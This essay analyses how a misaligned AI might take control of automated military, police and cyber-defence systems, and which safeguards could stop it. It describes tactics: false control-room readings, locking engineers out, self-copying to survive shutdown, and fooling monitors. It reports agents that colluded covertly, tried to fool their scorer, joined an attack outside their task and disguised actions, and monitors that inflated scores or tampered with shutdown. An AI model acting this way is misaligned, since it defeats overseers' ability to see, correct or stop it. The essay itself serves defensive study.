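The AI could also show people false readings, as the Stuxnet worm did at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until many of them broke, while playing back recordings of normal readings to the control room. The operators replaced the broken machines without knowing the cause. The clues to the sabotage came from outside the control-room displays. International inspectors noticed that Iran was removing unusually many centrifuges, and in 2010 a Belarusian security company found the worm while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting.

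In an AI takeover that worked like Stuxnet, screens would look normal while people lost the ability to affect what was really happening. For instance, an AI might secretly restart a server while still marking it "offline", or falsely report that it had deleted a copy of itself.

Deception becomes harder as people have more independent evidence. An AI that concealed its use of a thousand processors would also have to deal with the electricity meter, the cloud provider's bill and a technician who could hear the fans. By contrast, Stuxnet's makers had to deceive only the operators of one kind of equipment, which they had studied in detail.

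### Deciding who is locked out

The centre can also take away people's access. An engineer who tries to shut down an important system at night, from an administrator's account she rarely uses, looks much like an intruder. An AI in charge of containment could disable her account and give a believable reason. If the office doors and internal phones check the same account database, she might even have trouble reaching a colleague who could help.

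An AI couldn't lock engineers out for long without being discovered. If ten engineers lost access within an hour, they would soon talk to each other and suspect the system that had locked them out. But a few hours might be enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere.

The largest known example of security software locking people out of their computers was an accident. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its protection software for Windows. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because it has to watch and stop other programs, and an error there can crash the whole machine. The update made Falcon read past the end of its input data, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had been affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

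Many customers had set Falcon to install new versions late, so that others would discover any faults first. That setting did not cover this type of update, which went to everyone at once. Repairs were slow because machines that kept crashing were often unable to download the correction, and technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours.

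An AI that controlled a similar update channel could choose its targets, and might disable the computers of the people trying to stop it while leaving the rest running. But it would first have to get past the supplier's checks, and one supplier's updates don't reach every computer. The 8.5 million machines affected were less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike responded to the failure by releasing such updates in stages and giving customers more control over when they arrive.

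### What AI has done in defence tests

The most thorough public test of AI for defence was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Together the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

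This is impressive, but a SOC does different work. The systems examined source code, and no attacker was trying to stop or deceive them. The totals combine all seven teams, so an organisation using only one of the systems would have missed more. Repairs also have to be installed before they protect anyone.

AI can also find weaknesses in how an organisation has set up its computers. AISI tried several frontier models on its own cloud systems, and one weakness they found took five steps to exploit. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The UK government is also testing frontier models in its own defences, according to its publication *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

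### What AI has done in attack tests

AISI tests AI models by having them attack cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. Its range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. No model had completed another range, Cooling Tower, until a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in the spring of 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for both ranges and notes that the networks were undefended and the models started with access to them.

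Its harder range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has stronger protections than the earlier ranges, and nobody planted an attack route through it. A model starts without a password and must gain administrative control of the research systems. OpenAI's two Astra models gained this control in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

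| Test | System | Result | Active opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Cyber Challenge final (defence) | Seven teams' systems together | 54 planted flaws found, 43 repaired | None |
| The Last Ones (attack) | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts | None |
| The Last Ones (attack) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Cooling Tower (attack) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
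| Zero Energy (attack) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts | Automatic protection on machines, but no SOC |
| Zero Energy (attack) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed attempts | Same |
| Zero Energy (attack) | GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | Same |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that a model always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. The results on the older ranges are less precise, since they come from only ten attempts each.

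Zero Energy was also easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections. The simulated company had no real users or cloud services, although most organisations rely on the cloud.

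Zero Energy had no security operations centre (SOC), so neither people nor AI agents were responding to alerts. This omission matters most for AI control. AISI writes that its earlier Mythos tests did not penalise the model for actions that would trigger alerts, so they could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, as saying that the Zero Energy results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

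The running times are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a team that watched around the clock and read its alerts many chances to interrupt. A model that was trying to avoid detection might be slower. But GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours, so the newer model was nearly three times as fast, and the cost fell from $429 to $168.

### How quickly attackers are improving

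AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would multiply by about 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These estimates are rough, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and capped how much text a model could process to keep results comparable. Crowley writes that attackers adapt in hours while SOCs take years, and an organisation that slow would struggle to keep up with even the slower trend.

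Attackers may soon get similar abilities from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that these models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The developer could not switch off downloaded copies.

People still seem to direct the real attacks. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited known kinds of weakness and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

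### Military cyber agents

Governments might train an AI to evade defenders. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a fully autonomous cyber weapon could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even without being superintelligent.

The paper compares a rogue drone to an industrial accident because the drone soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, whereas a rogue program needs neither. It then goes through the stages of a cyberattack and finds that AI tools could already help with each one. The tools were weakest at reliably planning and directing a whole operation.

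Dubber and Lazar think states will want such weapons anyway. Threatening an enemy's electricity or water can put strong pressure on it. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an automatic system that would retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Fear of falling behind could lead governments to deploy these systems before testing them properly.

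The danger grows if the agent can copy itself. It could put copies, or parts of one large model, on machines in many countries and replace any that defenders removed. Cutting one cable or seizing one server would no longer stop it, because defenders would have to find every copy and might never be sure they had.

The AISI results have strengthened one part of this argument. When Dubber and Lazar wrote, a dependable planner was only a technical possibility, but general models have since carried out long attacks on simulated networks from start to finish. The part about survival is weaker, because a large model split between distant machines would have to rely on slow and unreliable connections. Dubber and Lazar accept this but call it an engineering problem that well-resourced states could probably solve within a few years. They also acknowledge that there was no public evidence that anyone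 had deployed such an agent.

They answer several other objections:

- Some critics think autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that network traffic follows clear rules, so software can interpret it more easily than a drone can interpret a street. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya could not adapt at all, yet they caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017.
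- Another objection is that copying a large model would produce enough traffic to expose it. They point out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without timely detection, and that an agent could put full copies only on machines with spare capacity.
- An international ban might seem simpler than better defences. They doubt that it would work, because states could not easily verify it and code spreads far more easily than nuclear material.

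The comparison with worms has limits. WannaCry and NotPetya were each only a few hundred kilobytes, so they could run on almost any vulnerable Windows computer. A large model needs powerful processors and a lot of memory, so defenders have far fewer places to search. Small components on ordinary machines could still do damage, but they couldn't do the planning.

Causing a catastrophe is different from gaining uncontested control, since an agent that destroyed a country's power grid might shut down its own computers. To stay in control, an AI would have to keep the networks working and keep people out of them. A military agent might be good at this, because its makers would have trained it to hide and kept its existence secret.

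### Whether to let AI run the defence

Defenders who refuse to use AI may lose to attackers who use it, but if they hand their work to AI, they have to trust it not to side with an attacker or pursue aims of its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human defenders fail against 70% of attacks by a capable AI, while defenders helped by a loyal AI fail against 20%. Each ordinary failure costs 1. Let q be the chance that the defending AI is secretly misaligned, and L the loss if it is. Without AI the expected loss per attack is 0.7. With AI it is

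0.2 × (1 − q) + q × L.

If q is 1%, using AI is better as long as L is below about 50. This makes the choice easy for a single company, since a disloyal AI might do five or ten times as much damage as an ordinary break-in. But if the same model defends the AI developer, the cloud providers, the police and the army, a betrayal could hit all of them at once and leave nobody to help the others, so L might be in the thousands. Because each organisation counts mainly its own losses, they could all make sensible choices and still leave the country dangerously dependent on one model.

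Some defensive work requires much less trust in an AI than other work does. An AI that repairs a flaw produces code that people can test and other systems can examine. It could hide a new weakness in the repair, but it keeps no power once the job is done, unlike an AI that controls accounts, which has power for as long as it holds that role. Organisations could therefore use AI heavily to repair software while limiting its authority over access.

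They could also give the AI uneven permissions. An agent that can raise alerts but not close them may waste the analysts' time, but it can't suppress a warning from another source. The agent could isolate a laptop immediately, but the order would expire after an hour unless a person renewed it. This would preserve most of the speed but create more work for small teams that already struggle with their alerts, so managers would be tempted to remove the limits.

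### Separate monitoring and offline recovery

A false display works best when everyone depends on it, so defenders could send a copy of the logs to storage that the main AI cannot alter. A separate team would then check the copy for signs that the main AI was hiding something, using software from an unrelated developer. That software should also use a different base model from the main AI. Electricity use, cooling and staff reports are useful because they don't come from the logs.

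Engineers also need a way back in if the AI locks them out. Many organisations keep emergency administrator accounts, with the passwords on paper in a safe. These accounts help only if the AI cannot disable them. A thief could also use them, so every login should alert staff through a channel outside the normal network.

Offline copies can help an organisation recover after an attack destroys nearly all its systems. When the NotPetya worm hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped almost every server holding the company's records of users and permissions. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline before the worm struck. Maersk used it to rebuild its network. A company can keep such a copy on purpose by disconnecting its backups, and it can test them regularly to check that they work. But if a misaligned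 AI had been inside the network for months, recent backups might contain its changes, so the company would also need older ones.

Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing important networks into separate parts and keeping manual controls for water and energy. They say operators often neglect these precautions because of cost or because they trust their digital defences too much. Ukraine needed manual controls in December 2015, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. An operator that has dismissed its crews cannot recover this way, even if the equipment still has manual controls.

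### Pulling the plug

People can disconnect a machine from the network in several ways, each less dependent on software than the last. The quickest is to tell a program on the machine to refuse all connections, but an AI that controls the machine might alter that program. Administrators can instead block the traffic at a switch or firewall, which works unless the AI has also taken over the network equipment. Removing the cable works whatever the software does, but someone has to be in the right room, know which cable to pull, and deal with any wireless link as well. The computer keeps running after it is disconnected, so the AI can continue to work on whatever it already has.

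Cutting the electricity also stops the computation, but staff have to do it inside the data centre, because batteries and diesel generators take over if the outside line is cut. Shutting off the power may also stop services for thousands of other customers, some of them hospitals, which gives the owner a strong reason to hesitate.

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance mistake disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet, and the engineers' remote tools failed as well. The company sent people to the sites, but building security and tamper-resistant equipment slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours. Similar security could delay people trying to disconnect an AI, especially if the AI controlled the doors. Mechanical keys and regular practice would help reduce that delay.

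The NCSC's general advice also recommends that organisations rehearse their response to an incident and be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. An executive is more likely to approve a shutdown if she knows from a rehearsal that patients and customers can manage without the system for a day.

Physical disconnection also becomes less effective as an AI spreads. One team can stop an AI that runs in a single building. But if it has full copies in 20 countries, and each country has an independent 95% chance of removing its copy, the chance of removing them all is about 36%. A slow but reliable shutdown procedure may therefore be enough for a model that has not yet escaped, provided someone it does not control notices its first attempt to escape.

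## What an AI would need besides automated institutions

In the five-step argument, a misaligned AI can stop hiding once it controls the machines that exercise force. A country could fully automate its army, police and cyber defence without giving an AI that control. The AI would also need the machines in all three services to act together, and to have fuel, spare parts and electricity for as long as people resisted. Every other armed power would have to be too weak to defeat the machines or unwilling to try, and the people at home would have to lack the time or the will to take the machines back.

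### Three services and one model

Suppose that an army, a police force and a cyber defence agency each run an AI system that has a hypothetical 10% chance of being misaligned. If the three systems are independent, the chance that all of them are misaligned is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all run on one base model and the fault lies in that model, the chance could be as high as 10%.

If a country uses three systems from separate suppliers, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% for the shared model. But in about nine out of ten of those cases only one system would be misaligned, and the other two services could help to stop it.

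Even a small shared risk would undo much of this benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something all three developers do, such as training on the same flawed data, makes all three systems misaligned, while each system's total risk stays at 10%. The chance that all three are misaligned is then about 1.1%, roughly eleven times what it would be if the systems were independent. A government therefore needs to know how similar its suppliers' models are, as well as how many suppliers it has.

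### How alike the suppliers' models are

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. The researchers knew of no public link between a Google model and one from the company Writer. The two still gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so an army that bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

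AI models from different companies also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar architecture and use of human feedback as possible reasons. Some answers may have leaked into the training data, so the exact figures are uncertain.

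Whether models agree too much depends on what their agreement is compared with. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, even unrelated models will often give it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the conclusion can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for tempting answers and tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together. Their method uses file compression, so it needs no access to a model's inner workings. Let C(x) and C(y) be the compressed lengths of two models' texts, and C(xy) the compressed length of the two texts joined together. The distance between them is

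[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

If the texts compress to 100 and 120 units separately and to 150 together, the distance is 50/120, or about 0.42. If they compress to 210 together, the distance is about 0.92, because the program could reuse little of one text to compress the other. The researchers also scrambled the texts and used the results to remove similarity that comes only from shared characters.

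They measured 38 models in this way and compared the models' mistakes on ten separate sets of test questions. Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer mistakes. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Variety seems to help, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

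These studies measured shared wrong answers, which do not prove that models would develop the same hidden aims. The results do show that a defence ministry should measure how independent its models are from each other instead of assuming that they are. The ministry could test candidate models on its own targeting or dispatch problems, look for pairs that share few errors, and host and update the paired models separately.

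### The attack on Hugging Face

Misaligned systems also have to find one another and cooperate. The best evidence that AI agents can organise themselves comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, went to OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt to investigate. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

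OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, which the test's makers had not intended. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in a software store that all the agents used, and that the others could read the folder names. It wrote a request for help as a folder name. Within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

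The agents soon worked out how to generate the hidden strings without breaking in. They wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject such answers, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it. One found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. On 11 July the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that extracted files from the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours took part.

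Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest of the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. None alerted a person, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so.

The group was often badly organised. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one announced a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. As far as METR found, the agents never discovered a general way to fool the scorer.

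The incident shows that copies of a model can form a large working group within hours, even when their developer meant to keep them apart. It is much weaker evidence that AIs would unite against people. About 95% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI research model and the rest were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident doesn't show whether unrelated models would have joined. The agents shared an interest in passing a test, and one researcher said that training had taught them to collaborate in certain situations. They tried to deceive the scorer far more often than they tried to deceive humans. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and could not rule out that the model had misled investigators about the agents, which included copies of itself.

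The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that when one copy of a model becomes misaligned during a task, other copies are likely to follow. It recommends always monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. Research by Kim and colleagues supports this advice. They found that a model grading another model's answers tends to accept the mistakes it would have made itself.

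A monitor might also protect the model it is supposed to check. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which an honest report would have led to another model's shutdown. Some monitoring models inflated the other model's scores or tampered with the shutdown mechanism. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports doubts that this was loyalty, since the models may only have been imitating human social behaviour. Either way, a government could not safely rely on such a monitor.

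A government could forbid the AI agents in its army from exchanging messages with those in its police. But developers want agents to cooperate, because they may do better work in groups. Anthropic, for example, gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source software projects.

### Fuel, repairs, electricity and chips

Even a well-coordinated army stops when its supplies run out, so an AI that wanted to keep control would also need a way to produce more. An MQ-9 drone can fly for roughly 27 hours before a ground crew has to refuel it. If the AI used drones at Ukraine's rate of about 9,000 a day, a stock of a million would last less than four months.

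The shortages would not all come at once. The times below are rough estimates for an AI that received no new supplies.

| Supply | How long the AI might last | Who provides it now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity for a data centre | A few days on diesel generators | Power station staff, line crews and fuel drivers |
| Fuel and ammunition | Days to months, depending on stocks | Refinery and munitions workers, drivers and loaders |
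| Repairs to vehicles and aircraft | Weeks to months | Mechanics and parts makers |
| AI chips | Years | Engineers and technicians in several countries |

Electricity is the most urgent need. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that people can survive without a constant supply of electricity but an AI cannot. An army loyal to humans could therefore threaten an AI by cutting power lines far from any guarded data centre, and line crews could do the same by refusing to repair them.

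Chips wear out more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by hardware. Software handled nearly all of them with little human help, though someone still had to replace the broken parts. If 10% of an AI's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have 59% after five years. A lack of new chips would therefore weaken it too slowly to help people in the first months.

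To rule for decades without people, an AI would also need to make chips. The forum discussion describes chip factories as the main difficulty and suggests, without data, that robots might need about a year to build an independent industry. That guess looks optimistic for the AI. TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached large-scale production only in late 2024, even though it could buy equipment from all over the world, including the machines for printing the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

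All of these supplies still need human workers, but this protects people less than it might seem, because an AI with a robot army could threaten the workers instead of replacing them. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argued that ruthless conquerors have extracted great wealth from occupied industrial countries. Most factories in German-occupied Western Europe kept producing, although many of their workers hated the occupiers. This suggests that whoever has military control can make people produce a good deal, at least for some years.

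But the Germans had soldiers and cooperative local officials to supervise the workers, and an AI would need machines that could supervise workers in thousands of workplaces. These machines would have to detect badly fitted parts as well as empty workstations. A misaligned AI might therefore prefer to hide until robots had taken over maintenance and transport. In that case, an estimate that counted only armed robots would place the threshold too early.

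To guard against this, human units with their own communications could keep physical custody of supplies such as fuel and ammunition, and release only what an automated force needed for an approved mission. The United States once did something similar with nuclear weapons. From 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs, and the armed forces objected that this would slow them down in a war. They gradually gained custody from the early 1950s. An army with automated forces would probably raise the same objection, and it would be right that human custody would slow it down.

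### Rival states and local forces

An AI that had secured its supplies at home might still face foreign armies. This problem came up in an argument over *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to create a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments trust and which eventually kills nearly everyone.

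Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that the rest of the world would not be so helpless. He argued that people could defend themselves only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control ran much of the world's physical security. He thought either outcome was possible. Some countries have centralised police forces and others have local ones, and governments could all come to depend on one contractor, such as Palantir, or combine local technology with open-source software.

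Kokotajlo agreed that such defences might prevent an instant total victory, but he thought they would not win the war that followed. France might protect its power grid and networks from a superintelligent hacker and still face a huge robot army built by the world's two largest economies. Another participant in the online discussion doubted that American police forces could resist an automated national military, even if the police used unrelated AI.

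Kokotajlo's reply depends heavily on Consensus-1 controlling both the United States and China. If a misaligned AI controlled only France's forces, either of the larger countries could probably defeat it. The AI would need to take control of several countries at nearly the same time or persuade the others to leave it alone. According to the forum discussion of robotic infrastructure, synchronised takeovers would be difficult because countries have such different governments. Secretly advising a dictator might work in one country, and winning an election through a puppet candidate in another.

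Different companies might supply AI to different units of one national military, so that no single model commanded the whole force. Kokotajlo considered this possible but expected the United States to reject it in his scenario, because it would slow the country in its race with China, officials would already believe their AI was aligned, and the AI would be skilled enough at politics to argue against the idea.

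In the discussion that followed, some people worried that AIs from unrelated developers might all be misaligned and agree to take control together and share the gains. Others asked why an AI would not instead side with people and report the plot in return for a reward. A government can use courts and contracts to make its promise of a reward credible, whereas AIs planning a coup would have to trust partners who were already breaking the law. The reply was that people might not be able to tell which AI was telling the truth, and that they might never offer a large enough reward.

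Nuclear weapons could protect either humans or the AI. An AI in one country would have to consider other countries' nuclear forces, some of which can act without instructions from home. British missile submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A threat to data centres and power stations might deter an AI that needed them. But if the AI had taken over a nuclear-armed state, it might control that state's missiles, and foreign governments would be very reluctant to invade. The United States and China, the countries most likely to build large robot armies, both have nuclear weapons.

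People in those countries would therefore depend mainly on forces inside their own borders. The US National Guard has about 430,000 members, and state governors command them unless the president takes control. If a misaligned AI ran the federal forces, Guard units with human crews might resist it, but only if they had their own fuel and ammunition, and vehicles that worked without federal software.

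Allies have separate armies, but shared software makes them less independent of one another. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven, the American targeting system, for its military command. Shared software helps allies fight together, but a fault in it could affect the countries most likely to come to one another's aid. Each ally could keep a separate system for its home defence, but it would have to pay for two systems and train people on both.

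### Taking the systems back

The attack on Hugging Face faded quickly once the agents lost their computers. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but it thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. One of them got an error message, assumed a server was overloaded, and decided to wait. An AI that expected people to resist would presumably prepare for losing its computers.

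People need working alternatives before they can safely take a system away from an AI. A country that had dismissed its infantry could not replace them quickly, since the US Army's initial infantry training lasts 22 weeks. A small human reserve might be enough if it only had to hold the fuel depots, power switches and data centre doors, rather than defeat the robots in open battle. Its equipment would have to be free of software that the AI could update.

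Skills disappear unless people practise them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. Armed forces could hold regular days on which units plan and fight without AI, and police could practise dispatching officers by radio. These exercises, along with practice at recovering computer networks offline, would show which services people can no longer run by hand. They might also make people more willing to switch the AI off.

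Contracts affect how soon a government can withdraw a system. The six months Trump gave federal agencies to stop using Claude may be reasonable in a commercial dispute, but would be far too long if a model had begun to act against people. A contract could require the supplier to store data in a format competitors can use, and to show in a timed test that the military can remove the product. The military would also need a replacement from another supplier, already cleared for classified networks.

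### What buyers can demand

A buyer can set such terms most easily before signing the contract. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that procurement should put a state's legal duties and its promises about military AI into practice. A buyer can turn a vague principle such as "reliability" into a requirement the supplier must meet. The contract can then specify what the supplier must prove and who is accountable for particular failures.

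The report recommends that states change their buying procedures to take these duties and promises into account at every stage. States should also publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing methods. It recommends discussing procurement in international talks, because each state is now trying to solve the same problems alone. It also says that states need to be able to test suppliers' claims independently.

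The buyer's ability to test models independently matters most for misaligned AI. A supplier may honestly believe that its model is safe and still be wrong, so the buyer needs staff who can test the model themselves, and it should repeat the tests after updates. Setting acceptable error rates would help less, since a model with hidden aims could have an excellent record until it acted on them.

Goussac and Boulanin write about lawful and reliable weapons in general, not about an AI takeover. They acknowledge that buyers often lack the technical knowledge to question suppliers, that some AI is opaque, and that companies want to protect commercial secrets. Traditional procurement suits large hardware projects such as the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. AI changes far too quickly for that process, so armed forces are shortening it, and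 they may remove checks as they do so.

### Rules for AI in government

A government also needs rules for what happens after it buys a system. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* deals mainly with leaders who might use obedient AI to seize power, a risk its author considers about as important as misalignment. Some of its proposals would help against both risks.

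One safeguard is to limit how much autonomous force any one person may command and to require several people to authorise its use. This would stop a single general from sending a whole robot army against parliament. It would stop a misaligned AI only if the limit also applied to software. Dividing the robots among ten commanders offers little protection if one model runs all ten groups. Approval would also have to require something the AI could not forge, such as physical keys. Geofencing, which prevents a weapon from working outside a set area, would not stop an AI that could change the boundary.

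Forethought also wants governments to keep full logs of their AI use and send automatic warnings of suspicious behaviour to a court or a legislative committee. AI agents can be easier to audit than officials because they leave written records that other AIs can search. But in the Hugging Face incident, about 7% of the agents' records contained actions the agents had disguised. The disguised actions METR found were small tests and easy to spot, and a more skilled system might leave less obvious traces. An oversight body would therefore need separate records and monitoring, as a cyber defence team would.

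Other proposals would help people outside the executive find out what it is doing. Whistleblowers in national security could speak to Congress, the Government Accountability Office could audit more secret systems, and legislators and judges would learn to use AI. Forethought proposes that any government-run AI project guarantee access to several parties, so that no single company controls all the technology. Forethought considers such rules achievable in the United States because Congress must pass defence and intelligence bills every year and can add provisions to them.

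### The cost in a military race

All of these safeguards take money or time, and a country that fears defeat may reject them. Separate suppliers require separate training and repairs. Human guards delay the release of ammunition, and a human reserve must be paid during years in which machines appear to do its work better. Forethought accepts this objection, since protecting a democracy is of little use if a foreign power then conquers it. It therefore prefers safeguards that do not greatly slow the adoption of AI or weaken its capabilities.

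How much requiring human approval weakens an army depends partly on which decisions need it. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has to fire before several people could approve, but there is rarely a legitimate reason to order a thousand drones into the capital within seconds. Requiring several people to approve changes of mission, but not each shot, would preserve most of an army's speed against a foreign enemy.

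Some safeguards would also help win an ordinary war. An enemy that hacks one supplier's model could disable every service that uses it, so a second supplier is useful even if both models are perfectly aligned. Manual skills help when an enemy jams communications, and local fuel stocks help when bombs cut the roads. A defence ministry can justify these measures without believing that its own AI might turn against it. Paying human soldiers to guard depots against the ministry's own robots will be much harder to justify, and these soldiers are likely to be among the first cut when money is short.
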